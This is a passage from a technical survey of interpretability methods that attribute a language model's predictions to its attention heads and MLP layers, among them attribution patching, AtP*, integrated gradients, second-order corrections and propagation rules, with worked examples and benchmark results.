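so the change in scale multiplies everything the other components contributed. If removing a head changes the scale by 1% and the other components supply a logit of 30, the error is about 0.3, which may exceed the head's own contribution. If they supply a logit difference of 3, the error is about 0.03. Baroni and colleagues measured single logits, so the error for logit differences is probably smaller. Computing the exact direct effect also takes little extra work, since it needs only saved vectors, but the exact effects no longer add up to the logits.

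Both versions measure only direct effects, so they leave out what a component does through other components or at earlier tokens. In the Mary and John task, a shortlist based on direct scores alone would include the name movers but not the heads that detect the repeated name at the second "John".

A component with a high direct score can also have a small total effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) scored every layer of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on factual prompts, first by its direct contribution to the top answer and then by ablation. They expected ablation to give the larger number, since it removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers it gave the smaller one, because later layers changed their outputs in ways that counteracted the ablation. The two scores were well correlated only in the late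 layers. Computing the direct score doesn't trigger this compensation, since it removes nothing, but the score also doesn't predict the effect of an ablation.

A direct score may credit a component for an effect that other components cancel. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a first-layer head in a four-layer model. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote a negative copy of its output, and together they removed about 90% of that output from the residual stream. Direct logit attribution still gave the first-layer head its full score and gave the later heads roughly opposite scores.

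One of the prompts Janiak and colleagues used was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". The early head seemed to favour "bottom" over "top". But its score stayed the same when they fed it unrelated text, so it could not have been using the prompt to choose the answer. The same test sharply changed the scores of the other high-scoring heads. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different right answers, which removes a constant contribution like this one, and checking with activation patching. This example is one head in a very small model, although McGrath and colleagues saw signs of similar cancellation by MLP layers in their model.

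### Tracing the prediction backward

To find components that work through others, Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, trace a prediction back from the last layer to the input. The search has four steps:

1. Start with the residual stream at the last token after the final layer.
2. Split it into the vectors that add up to it. After an MLP layer, these are the MLP's output and the stream before it. After an attention layer, they are the earlier stream and one vector for each head and each token that the head attends to.
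3. Give every vector an importance between 0 and 1, and discard those below a threshold $\tau$.
4. Move to the earlier stream states that the remaining vectors came from, and repeat until the search reaches the input.

The importance of a vector depends on how close it lies to the sum. If $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, then

$$\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\; 0\big),$$

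$$\mathrm{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \mathrm{proximity}(z_k, y)},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose the vectors (3, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 0) sum to (3, 1), which has length 4 by this measure.

| Vector | Distance from the sum | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0.6 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
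| (−1, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The third vector scores zero because it points against the sum, although removing it would change the result from (3, 1) to (4, 1). A vector can also score zero by overshooting the sum. If one head had written (10, 0) and others had cancelled most of it, its distance from (3, 1) would be 8 and its proximity 0. The measure therefore tends to miss components that point against the sum or that others largely cancel, even when their effects are large.

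The threshold sets the length of the shortlist. Ferrando and Voita used 0.04 to draw the routes for a Mary and John sentence in GPT-2 small, and 0.01 for Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The search applies the threshold separately at each step and doesn't multiply importances along a route. A vector that makes up 5% of an early state therefore passes at 0.04, even if that state reaches the output only through a chain of other 5% contributions. MLP layers also pass more easily than heads, because the method splits an attention layer into many small vectors but leaves an MLP layer whole.

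The LM Transparency Tool runs this search and displays the result as a graph over tokens and layers. One pass yields the routes for every position in the text, and the user can adjust the threshold to show fewer or more connections. Clicking on an attention connection shows which head was mostly responsible for it and how the other heads in the layer scored. Clicking on an MLP layer lists the neurons that contributed most. Other tools often list the most active neurons instead, but a neuron can be very active and still add little to the result. Tufanov and colleagues tested the tool on models with up to 30 billion parameters. For simplicity, they built it to run on a single machine, so it may not work with models that need several.

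### What the routes recovered

Ferrando and Voita compared their routes with mechanisms that other researchers had found by patching GPT-2 small. On the Mary and John task, they counted how often each head appeared in the routes. Wang and colleagues had already identified most of the frequent heads. Several others appeared in the routes for nearly every prompt but not in the patching results. When Ferrando and Voita subtracted the frequencies for prompts with three different names, these general-purpose heads dropped out and the task-specific ones remained.

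The search took 5 seconds for a batch of 50 examples. ACDC, an automated search that patches connections between components one at a time, took 8 minutes, according to its developers. The times come from separate studies, so the hundredfold speed-up is only approximate.

Because the search needs no contrast prompts, Ferrando and Voita could also run it on ordinary text. Across 1,000 sentences of web text, some of the most important heads in Llama 2-7B drew mainly on the token just before the current one. Others, in the lower layers, joined the pieces of words that had been split into several tokens. Researchers studying one narrow task could easily overlook these general-purpose functions.

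Other heads mattered only for particular kinds of text. Some of the most important heads for addition scored among the lowest on web text, and separate groups of heads were important for code and for languages other than English. Some of the code heads promote words such as "return", "iOS" and "Xcode", which fits their high scores on code. A shortlist based on general text would have left out some of the most important addition heads, so even a method that works on any text needs prompts that match the behaviour under study.

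### Contribution and causal effect

Ferrando and Voita argue that patching depends too much on the contrast prompt. In their example, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Earlier researchers used a start year ending in 01 as the contrast. With that contrast, the heads that handle the comparison looked equally important on both prompts, presumably because the model still had to choose a number above 01. With a start year ending in 00, their importance fell. Ferrando and Voita add that their method makes no interventions, so later components can't compensate and distort the scores.

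The objection is that a component can contribute a large share of a sum without affecting the answer. The proximity formula does not include an output word, so the routes behind a prediction are the same whether the researcher asks about "Mary" or "John". A head that adds the same large vector to every prompt may score highly without influencing the choice between the names. Ferrando and Voita had to compare two kinds of prompt to remove such heads. Their method can therefore identify active components without contrast prompts, but it needs them to identify components specific to a task.

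Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested this independently in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, and classed the method as "non-causal". They kept only the highest-scoring connections, replaced all others with their values on contrast prompts, and measured how far the model's behaviour departed from normal. The score is the average departure over shortlists of many lengths, so zero is best. The table compares the routes with two versions of attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of patching. One version uses contrast prompts and the other uses average outputs.

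| Task and model | Random | Information flow routes | Attribution patching, average outputs | Attribution patching, contrast prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Mary and John, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Simple multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
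| Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The routes beat a random choice in eight of the 11 combinations of task and model and did worse in the other three. The test favours methods that use the same contrast prompts as the evaluation, but this can't explain the whole gap, since attribution patching with average outputs also beat the routes in all 11 cases. The routes did better on a small model that Mueller and colleagues had trained to contain a known mechanism, where they separated true connections from false ones with a score of 0.71, compared with 0.73 for attribution patching with contrast prompts and 0.44 for random scores.

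Based on these results, information flow routes seem more useful for exploring what a model does on unfamiliar text than for finding the components behind a specific answer. The strong overlap with known heads in GPT-2 small doesn't seem to carry over reliably to larger models.

### Following a contribution through later layers

Newer methods are designed to trace each contribution to a chosen word while still using a single pass. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits a residual stream state into parts, one for each component of interest, and carries them forward through the remaining layers. It holds all attention weights and neuron activations at their original values, so the parts always add up to the true state, and each part's share of the final logit includes its effects through later components.

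Contributions can add up to the exact total and still be divided unfairly. When several parts feed the same neuron, DePass divides the neuron's output between them with a softmax, so a part that supplies no input still receives a share. If one part supplies an input of 2 and another supplies 0, they receive 88% and 12% of the output. Because the attention weights are fixed, a head also gets no credit for changing where a later head attends, which is the main function of the heads that steer the name movers.

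Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, work in the opposite direction. They start with the vector $u_w$ for the chosen word and carry it backward. Suppose a later head moves information from position $j$ to the last position $i$. Ignoring the scale factor, whatever is in the stream at $j$ adds to the logit through that head by

$$a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O \cdot u_w = x_j \cdot \big(a_{ij}\, W_V W_O\, u_w\big).$$

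The vector in brackets plays the same role at position $j$ as $u_w$ does at the end. Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) sums such vectors over all later heads and neurons to get one "effective target" for each position and layer. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the effective target at its position and layer. This extends direct logit attribution to components that act through other components or at earlier tokens. LTP also estimates how each head's attention weights would respond, so steering heads can receive credit.

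The whole calculation takes one forward and one backward pass, however many components there are, whereas DePass and patching need more computation as the number of items scored grows. On a reading-comprehension dataset, LTP took 129 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 5,371 for activation patching and 5,452 for DePass. On a dataset of short factual prompts, LTP took 5 seconds and the other two methods took 15 each.

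Jantsch and colleagues then ranked the heads and neurons of Llama 3.1 8B and ablated them by setting their outputs to zero. Removing the top-ranked components destroyed the answer under nearly every ranking method, so this test barely distinguishes the methods. The more informative test kept only the top-ranked components and measured how much of the right answer's original probability remained, averaged over shortlists of different lengths.

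| Ranking | Factual recall | Mary and John |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.6% | 27.5% |
| Information flow routes | 34.7% | 29.2% |
| Attribution patching | 81.4% | 84.4% |
| Attention heads by activation size | 93.4% | 93.1% |
| LTP | 123.5% | 86.9% |

LTP performed best on factual recall, but on the Mary and John task it did worse than ranking heads by activation size, a method that does not take the answer into account. That ranking covers only heads, so the two methods may not be directly comparable. In Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model in the study, LTP performed best on both tasks, with 187.6% and 126.9%.

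Jantsch and colleagues treat a higher percentage as better, but a figure above 100% means the reduced model is more confident than the full one. On the Mary and John task, the answer's probability rose above 140% of its original value, then fell as components that lower it were added back. A ranking that puts helpful components first and harmful ones last will score well on this test while leaving out part of the mechanism. LTP follows the logit of one word, so it also tends to miss components that help the answer by suppressing its competitors. Using a logit difference as the target should reduce this problem.

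The LTP scores also depend on how the researcher chooses to split credit. By default, half of the credit passing through a head follows the information it moves and half follows its attention weights, with a similar split inside MLP layers. Jantsch and colleagues varied these shares on the Mary and John task. For each split, they measured the probability remaining when the top components were kept and subtracted the probability remaining when they were removed. The difference was 88 points with the default split. It fell to 30 when no credit passed through the attention weights or the corresponding gates in the MLP layers, close to the 29 points for information flow routes. This suggests that much of the mechanism lies in how components steer one another. The difference rose to 153 when nine-tenths of the MLP credit went to the gates.

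A direct comparison with activation patching is better evidence for LTP as a filter. Across the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B on the Mary and John task, the two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.80. Among the heads with a real effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and the signs always agreed. The two top-20 lists shared 14 heads, so inspecting only LTP's top 20 would have missed six of patching's top 20.

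Propagation rules can also estimate patching effects when combined with a contrast prompt. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, 2025) replaces the gradients in attribution patching with these rules, which requires a second forward pass. For the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large on the Mary and John task, its estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with exact patching, compared with 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching.

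## Estimating every component's effect from gradients

Activation patching measures effects exactly but needs a separate run of the model for every component. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once, using the same kind of gradients used to train models. Neel Nanda proposed it under that name in 2022, and several later methods are corrections to it.

### The basic estimate

The gradient of the output metric with respect to a component is a list of slopes, one for each number in the component's output. Each slope is the rate at which the metric changes when that number rises very slightly. If the rest of the model responded in a straight line, multiplying the slopes by the actual change in the output would give the exact effect of patching. Kramár and colleagues write the resulting estimate, the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, as

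$$\hat{I}(n; x) = \big(v - n(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(M(x))}{\partial n},$$

where $n(x)$ is the component's output on the original prompt and $v$ is its output on the contrast prompt. Suppose a head writes (2, 1) on the original prompt and (0.5, 2) on the contrast prompt, and the slopes of the logit difference are (0.8, −0.4). The change is (−1.5, 1), so the estimate is −1.2 − 0.4 = −1.6. Patching this head should lower the logit difference by about 1.6 points.

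The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save every component's output.
2. Run it on the contrast prompt and save the outputs again.
3. Compute the gradient of the metric on the original prompt with one backward pass.
4. For every component, multiply the change in output by the slopes and add up the products.

The backward pass applies the chain rule layer by layer from the metric back to the input, so it produces a slope for every component. These slopes include effects that pass through later components, so the result estimates each component's total effect, whereas direct logit attribution covers only the direct effect.

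Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every node on a prompt pair. Scoring all the neurons of Chinchilla 70B this way at 1,024 positions on 128 pairs takes 384 passes, while exact patching would take about 344 billion runs.

### Choices that carry over from patching

The formula also works for ablation. With zero as the replacement value, it becomes

$$\hat{I}_{\text{zero}}(n; x) = -\, n(x) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(M(x))}{\partial n}.$$

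"Activation times gradient", a common importance score in work on pruning, is attribution patching for zero ablation with the sign reversed. Kramár and colleagues note that Michel and colleagues used a similar formula in 2019 to choose which heads to cut. The score needs no contrast prompt, but zero may be far from the component's normal output, and a straight-line estimate usually gets worse with distance. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the estimate's error for the attention heads of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The median error was 7.4% when the contrast prompt replaced one token with a random one and 18.3% under zero ablation.

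The slopes estimate the effect of noising when taken on the original prompt, and of denoising when taken on the contrast prompt, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does. The change in a component's output differs only in sign between the two, but the slopes may be quite different.

The output metric needs more care than in exact patching. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that KL divergence from the original predictions doesn't work. It is zero for the unpatched run and can never be negative, so the unpatched run is a minimum, where the gradient is zero and every component would score zero. The logit difference avoids this problem and is closer to linear than most alternatives. For 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, Zhang and Wang found an error of 38.9% with the logit difference and 40.9%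 with log probability. The gap is small and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so most of the error in this case arose before the final logits.

Kramár and colleagues also depart slightly from exact patching when they average over prompts. They take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging, so a head whose effects cancel out across prompts may get a high estimate even though its exact score is near zero. They accept such false positives because they can catch them by measuring the high scorers exactly, but would not discover an important component that was left off the shortlist.

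### Scoring connections

Researchers often want to know which later components use a head's output as well as whether the head matters. Edge attribution patching, which Syed and colleagues introduced, scores each connection between two components. Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, changing component $i$ only as component $j$ receives it changes $j$'s input by exactly the change in $i$'s output. The estimate is therefore

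$$\hat{I}(i \to j) = \big(v_i - n_i(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(M(x))}{\partial h_j},$$

where $h_j$ is the input to component $j$. One backward pass gives the slopes for every component's input, so the number of passes stays at three. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections when each head's queries, keys and values count as separate inputs. Zhang and Wang scored all of them on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds.

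Syed and colleagues compared edge attribution patching with ACDC, the automated search that patches connections one at a time, on three tasks whose mechanisms researchers had already worked out by hand. Edge attribution patching recovered the known connections better on two tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third.

They then checked the estimates against exact patching on a task in which a small model completes Python documentation. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variance in the true effects, and judging by the fitted line, they were about twice as large as those effects. A method can apparently rank the known connections well even when its individual estimates are poor, although the hand-made explanations are imperfect and may favour one method over another. For the largest outliers, the metric changed steeply at first and then levelled off as the researchers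 gradually moved the connection toward its contrast value, so the initial slope overstated the total change.

### Saturation

Underestimating a component's effect is worse for a filter than overestimating it. If the curve is nearly flat at the start and steepens later, the estimate will be close to zero even though the component has a large effect.

Attention weights often produce this error. When only one key changes, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

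$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here $z$ is the attention logit of that key, the match between query and key before the softmax, measured relative to the other keys. Suppose $z$ is 6 on the original prompt and −2 on the contrast prompt. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the slope of the sigmoid at 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient estimate is 0.0025 × (−8) = −0.02, which is too small by a factor of about 44.

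Kramár and colleagues correct this in AtP\*, their improved version of attribution patching. The softmax is easy to compute, so they apply it exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after it:

$$\hat{I}_{QK} = \big(a_{\text{patched}} - a\big) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(M(x))}{\partial a},$$

where $a$ is the list of attention weights on the original prompt and $a_{\text{patched}}$ is the list after the query or key has changed. In the example, this formula uses the true change of −0.88.

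For queries, the new weights come from combining each query on the contrast prompt with the original keys. This takes about as much work as the attention computation in a normal run. Keys are harder, because one key affects the attention weights at every later position, and recomputing whole lists of weights for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that changing one key leaves the ratios between all the other softmax weights unchanged. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the patch reduces the first to 0.2, the other two share the remaining 0.8 in the same ratio of 3 to 1, which gives 0.6 and 0.2. The method therefore needs only one new number per query and key. The whole correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

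The test used Pythia-12B with a prompt about Barcelona and Spain and a contrast prompt about Beijing and China. Plain attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low, and in many of these cases the patch changed the attention weights a lot. The correction removed most of the bad rankings.

The correction applies only when the component under test is a query or key. If an earlier head acts by changing a later head's query, its estimate still relies on the gradient through the flat part of the later head's softmax. The heads that steer the name movers in the Mary and John task work this way, so AtP\* may still underestimate them. Kramár and colleagues describe an extension of the method to connections between components, which would help estimate the effect of a head's connection to a later query or key.

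### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients is a more general remedy for saturation. Instead of one slope at the start, the researcher takes slopes at several points between the two outputs and averages them:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{IG}}(n; x) = \big(v - n(x)\big) \cdot \frac{1}{S} \sum_{k=1}^{S} \left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}\right|_{\,n(x) + t_k (v - n(x))},$$

where each $t_k$ is a fraction of the way from the original output to the contrast output. For the sigmoid, five evenly spaced points between 6 and −2 have these slopes:

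| Attention logit | 5.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.005 | 0.026 | 0.105 | 0.240 | 0.178 |

Their average is 0.111, and multiplying it by −8 gives −0.89, close to the true −0.88. As more points are added, the estimate converges on the exact effect, because integrating a function's slope along a path gives its total change.

That guarantee holds only if one component moves while all the others keep their original values or respond as they would to an exact patch. Each component therefore needs its own series of passes. Zhang and Wang calculate that using ten points for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days for one task. Exact patching needs only 1,024 forward passes per prompt, so integrating separately for each head makes little sense as a way to save compute. They use it mainly as a standard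 of accuracy.

EAP-IG, which combines integrated gradients with edge attribution patching, reduces the computation by changing all the components' activations together. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, credits it to Hanna and colleagues. At each step, the researcher either blends the two prompts' activations in the same proportion throughout the model, or blends only the input vectors and computes the other activations from them. Each step then needs one backward pass, so five steps take five forward and five backward passes, regardless of the number of components.

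However, EAP-IG doesn't converge on the activation patching effect of a single component, no matter how many steps it uses. When every component moves together, the slope for one head depends on how far all the others have moved. A head whose effect appears only after another head has changed can therefore get a nonzero score, even though patching it alone would do nothing. This may be useful to someone looking for a whole mechanism.

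### Cancellation

Attribution patching can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit difference directly and causes later layers to subtract 0.9. Its total effect is 0.1. If the gradient gives the direct effect correctly but overstates the indirect one by 10%, the estimate is

$$1.0 - 0.99 = 0.01,$$

which is only a tenth of the true value. A modest error in one large term becomes a huge error in the small difference, and the head may drop thousands of places in the ranking.

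The second correction in AtP\*, called GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer. Each time, it sets the gradient through that layer to zero, which removes all routes that pass through it. With $L$ layers, the score is

$$\hat{c}(n) = \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat{I}_{\ell}(n; x)\big|,$$

where $\hat{I}_{\ell}$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ dropped. Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Dropping that layer leaves the direct effect of 1.0. Dropping the head's own layer leaves 0, and dropping any of the other ten leaves 0.01. The score is 1.1/11 = 0.1, which happens to equal the true effect. With more layers it would be lower, but still several times the original estimate.

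Taking absolute values before averaging is essential, because positive and negative estimates could otherwise cancel again. Most components depend on few later layers, so dropping a layer usually doesn't change their estimates, and their scores change little.

To check whether cancellation explained the errors, Kramár and colleagues looked at the three neurons in Pythia-12B whose estimates GradDrop improved most. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which is strong evidence of cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect routes.

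Correcting for cancellation takes one backward pass per layer, or about half that if the researcher reuses intermediate results. For a model with 80 layers, this is much more computation than a single pass, but still a tiny fraction of what exact patching of every neuron requires. The correction also helps less when the researcher averages over many prompts, because effects that nearly cancel on one prompt often cancel less exactly on the next. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP\* mainly for single prompt pairs. For averages over many prompts, they suggest the softmax correction alone for attention and plain attribution patching for neurons. They also provide a statistical bound on the effects AtP\* may have missed.

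### Curvature in the rest of the model

Zhang and Wang ask how a researcher can tell which estimates to trust. Write $\delta = v - n(x)$ for the change in the component's output. The true effect is then

$$I = \underbrace{g \cdot \delta}_{\text{attribution patching}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta}_{\text{second-order term}} + \text{remainder},$$

where $g$ is the gradient. The Hessian $H$ is a table of second derivatives, which describe how the slopes themselves change as the output moves. Attribution patching leaves out the second and third terms.

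Zhang and Wang found that the missing curvature can't be estimated well from the component itself, for example from how sharply a neuron's own activation function bends. Across three models, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimates with local curvature produced errors above 750%, far worse than no correction. The later attention layers, MLP layers and rescaling steps all bend the response too, and local curvature doesn't measure their effect.

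They present this as a reason earlier fixes, including AtP\*, were incomplete. That seems fair for the softmax correction, which treats everything after the softmax as linear. It fits GradDrop less well, since GradDrop deals with routes through the whole network.

The Hessian $H$ is far too large to write out, but the second-order term needs only its product with $\delta$. The researcher computes the gradient $g$, takes its dot product with $\delta$, and differentiates the result in a second backward pass to get $H\delta$. The Hessian-vector correction adds half of $\delta \cdot H\delta$ to the attribution patching estimate.

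The same term yields a reliability score:

$$R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|g \cdot \delta|}.$$

This is the size of the correction relative to the original estimate. When it is near 0, the estimate is probably sound, and when it is near 1 or more, the correction could change the estimate's size or even its sign.

In the sigmoid example, the first-order estimate is −0.02 and the second-order term is −0.08, so the reliability score is 4, a clear sign that the first-order estimate is unreliable. But the corrected estimate is −0.10, still far from the actual change of −0.88. The sigmoid is so flat near 6 that even its curvature there gives little indication of the steep drop between 2 and −1. Zhang and Wang handle such cases by splitting the change into several equal steps and computing a new gradient and correction at the start of each.

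| Method | Estimated change in the attention weight |
|---|---|
| Gradient only | −0.02 |
| One second-order step | −0.10 |
| Two steps | −1.09 |
| Five steps | −0.92 |
| Ten steps | −0.89 |
| Exact | −0.88 |

Two steps overshoot because the second starts at 2, where the curve is steep and getting steeper. Once the steps are small enough, doubling their number divides the error by about four. Five second-order steps need ten backward passes, whereas the five-point average above reached −0.89 with five. Integrated gradients is therefore the better choice for this curve.

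### How much the correction helps

Zhang and Wang compared estimates with exact patching for attention heads. To measure error, they averaged the absolute errors for the five heads with the largest true effects, then divided by the range of true effects across all heads.

| Task and model | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
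| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Mary and John, Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Factual recall, Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Mary and John, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Factual recall, Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

Five steps reduced the error by 82% on the Mary and John task in Llama 3.1 8B, the best result on a larger model. On the same task in Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error, much as two steps overshoot in the sigmoid example. Factual recall barely improved in either model. The result for integrated gradients on Gemma is odd because the method should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows. Either ten points were far too few, or part of the remaining error comes from something other than curvature along the path.

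These errors can keep an important head off a shortlist. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small belongs to the mechanism that tracks the repeated name in the Mary and John task. Its true effect was 0.765, which ranked it seventh. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a shortlist of 26 heads would have left it out. The second-order correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to twelfth. The head's reliability score of 1.32 would also have marked it as a doubtful case.

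The reliability score catches most of the large errors but also flags many estimates with smaller ones. In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons of Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. The score can also miss large errors because it ignores terms beyond the second order. For example, a sigmoid is steepest at 0 and has no curvature there, so an attention logit that moves from 0 to 8 gets a reliability score of 0. The gradient estimate of the rise in attention weight is 2.0, while the true rise is 0.5, and the whole error comes from the higher-order terms.

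Zhang and Wang suggest scoring all components with attribution patching, flagging those with high reliability scores, and correcting only these. They report that on GPT-2 small this kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. But computing the score already requires computing the one-step correction, which is part of its numerator. The score seems more useful for deciding which components to correct with several steps or measure exactly.

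The cost of the correction also depends on how the researcher computes it. A correction for one component in isolation takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while patching that component exactly takes a single forward pass. The method can save compute only if many components share the same passes. Zhang and Wang describe a shared version with two backward passes per prompt, but moving all components together gives component $i$ the term

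$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_j \delta_i^{\top} H_{ij}\, \delta_j,$$

which mixes its own curvature ($j = i$) with its interactions with every other component. That may be acceptable for a ranking, although it is no longer quite the quantity in the derivation. A later paper by the same two researchers and a colleague takes a different approach and learns the errors from a few exact measurements.

### Replacing gradients with propagation rules

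Relevance patching, or RelP, differs from attribution patching only in the backward pass, where Rezaei Jafari treats some quantities as constants that a true gradient would allow to vary:

- The scale factor $s$ that normalizes the residual stream stays fixed, which removes one source of curvature.
- A neuron's activation function becomes multiplication by a fixed number, equal to its current output divided by its current input.
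- Where an MLP layer multiplies two signals together, as many recent models do, each signal gets half of the credit.

The rule for activation functions replaces the slope of the curve at one point with the slope of the straight line from the origin to that point. For example, SiLU, a common activation function defined as $x\,\sigma(x)$, has an output of −0.27 when its input is −1. The true slope there is 0.07, and the line from the origin has a slope of 0.27. If patching moves the input to 2, the output rises by 2.03. The gradient gives 0.22 for this change, and the rule gives 0.81. Both are too low, but the rule is closer. The rule is exact if the patch sets the input to zero.

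Rezaei Jafari tested RelP on 100 prompt pairs from the Mary and John task and measured the correlation between each method's scores and those from exact patching. The contrast prompt in each pair swaps the two names. The table covers whole attention layers, whole MLP layers and the full residual stream.

| Model | Attention: attribution patching | Attention: RelP | MLP: attribution patching | MLP: RelP | Stream: attribution patching | Stream: RelP |
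|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.230 | 0.549 |

RelP's largest gains over attribution patching are in the MLP layers of the GPT-2 models. Nanda had already noticed that attribution patching does badly on the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, a layer that works almost like a second table of word vectors. RelP seems to fix this problem. For attention, attribution patching was often nearly as good as RelP, and in GPT-2 small it was slightly better. RelP's correlations were lowest in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. That is only one model, but it is a reason not to assume that near-perfect correlations in GPT-2 will carry over to larger models.

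Rules of this kind can also replace integrated gradients. For subject-verb agreement in the very small model Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari selected learned features with RelP and with integrated gradients at ten points. The two selections preserved about the same share of the model's behaviour, and RelP needed only one backward pass. However, someone must choose suitable rules for each architecture. The comparison of neurons with learned features by Arora and colleagues, described earlier, used a version of these rules, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses the same one.

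### Estimating joint changes

Accurate estimates of single-component effects still miss components that duplicate one another. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of this problem inside a single attention head. Suppose a head splits its attention equally between two earlier tokens, each with a value of 1. Blocking either token shifts all the attention to the other, so the output stays at 1. Blocking both forces the head to attend elsewhere, and the output falls to 0.

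The gradient has the same blind spot. If $a_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$ and $g_j$ is the slope of the metric with respect to that weight, the slope with respect to the attention logit $z_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j} = a_j \sum_{k \neq j} a_k\, (g_j - g_k).$$

When the tokens that receive nearly all the attention have equal slopes, every difference $g_j - g_k$ between them is zero, and the other terms are negligible because their weights are tiny. The logit then seems irrelevant even if the head's output is crucial. Edin and colleagues found this pattern in every input they examined, averaging 65 to 1,200 cases per input depending on the model and dataset.

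Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) makes three changes to the backward pass. The first recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads the attention weights more evenly. Tokens with different values then receive some weight, so the differences in the formula no longer all disappear. This imitates the effect of changing several attention logits together. The second holds the normalization scale fixed, as RelP does.

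The third change corrects double counting where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Suppose a query is $4X$ and a key is $5X$, with $X = 3$. Their product is 12 × 15 = 180, and setting $X$ to zero would remove all of it. The gradient estimate adds the effect through the query to the effect through the key, giving a drop of 360. GIM halves the gradient, which gives the correct drop of 180.

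Halving is exact in this case only because the replacement value is zero. If $X$ changes from 3 to 2, the product falls from 180 to 80, a loss of 100. The ordinary gradient gives an estimate of 120, and halving it to 60 makes it less accurate. Edin and colleagues call the rule an oversimplification because one component may affect the query much more than the key. They keep it because removing it from GIM usually made the results worse.

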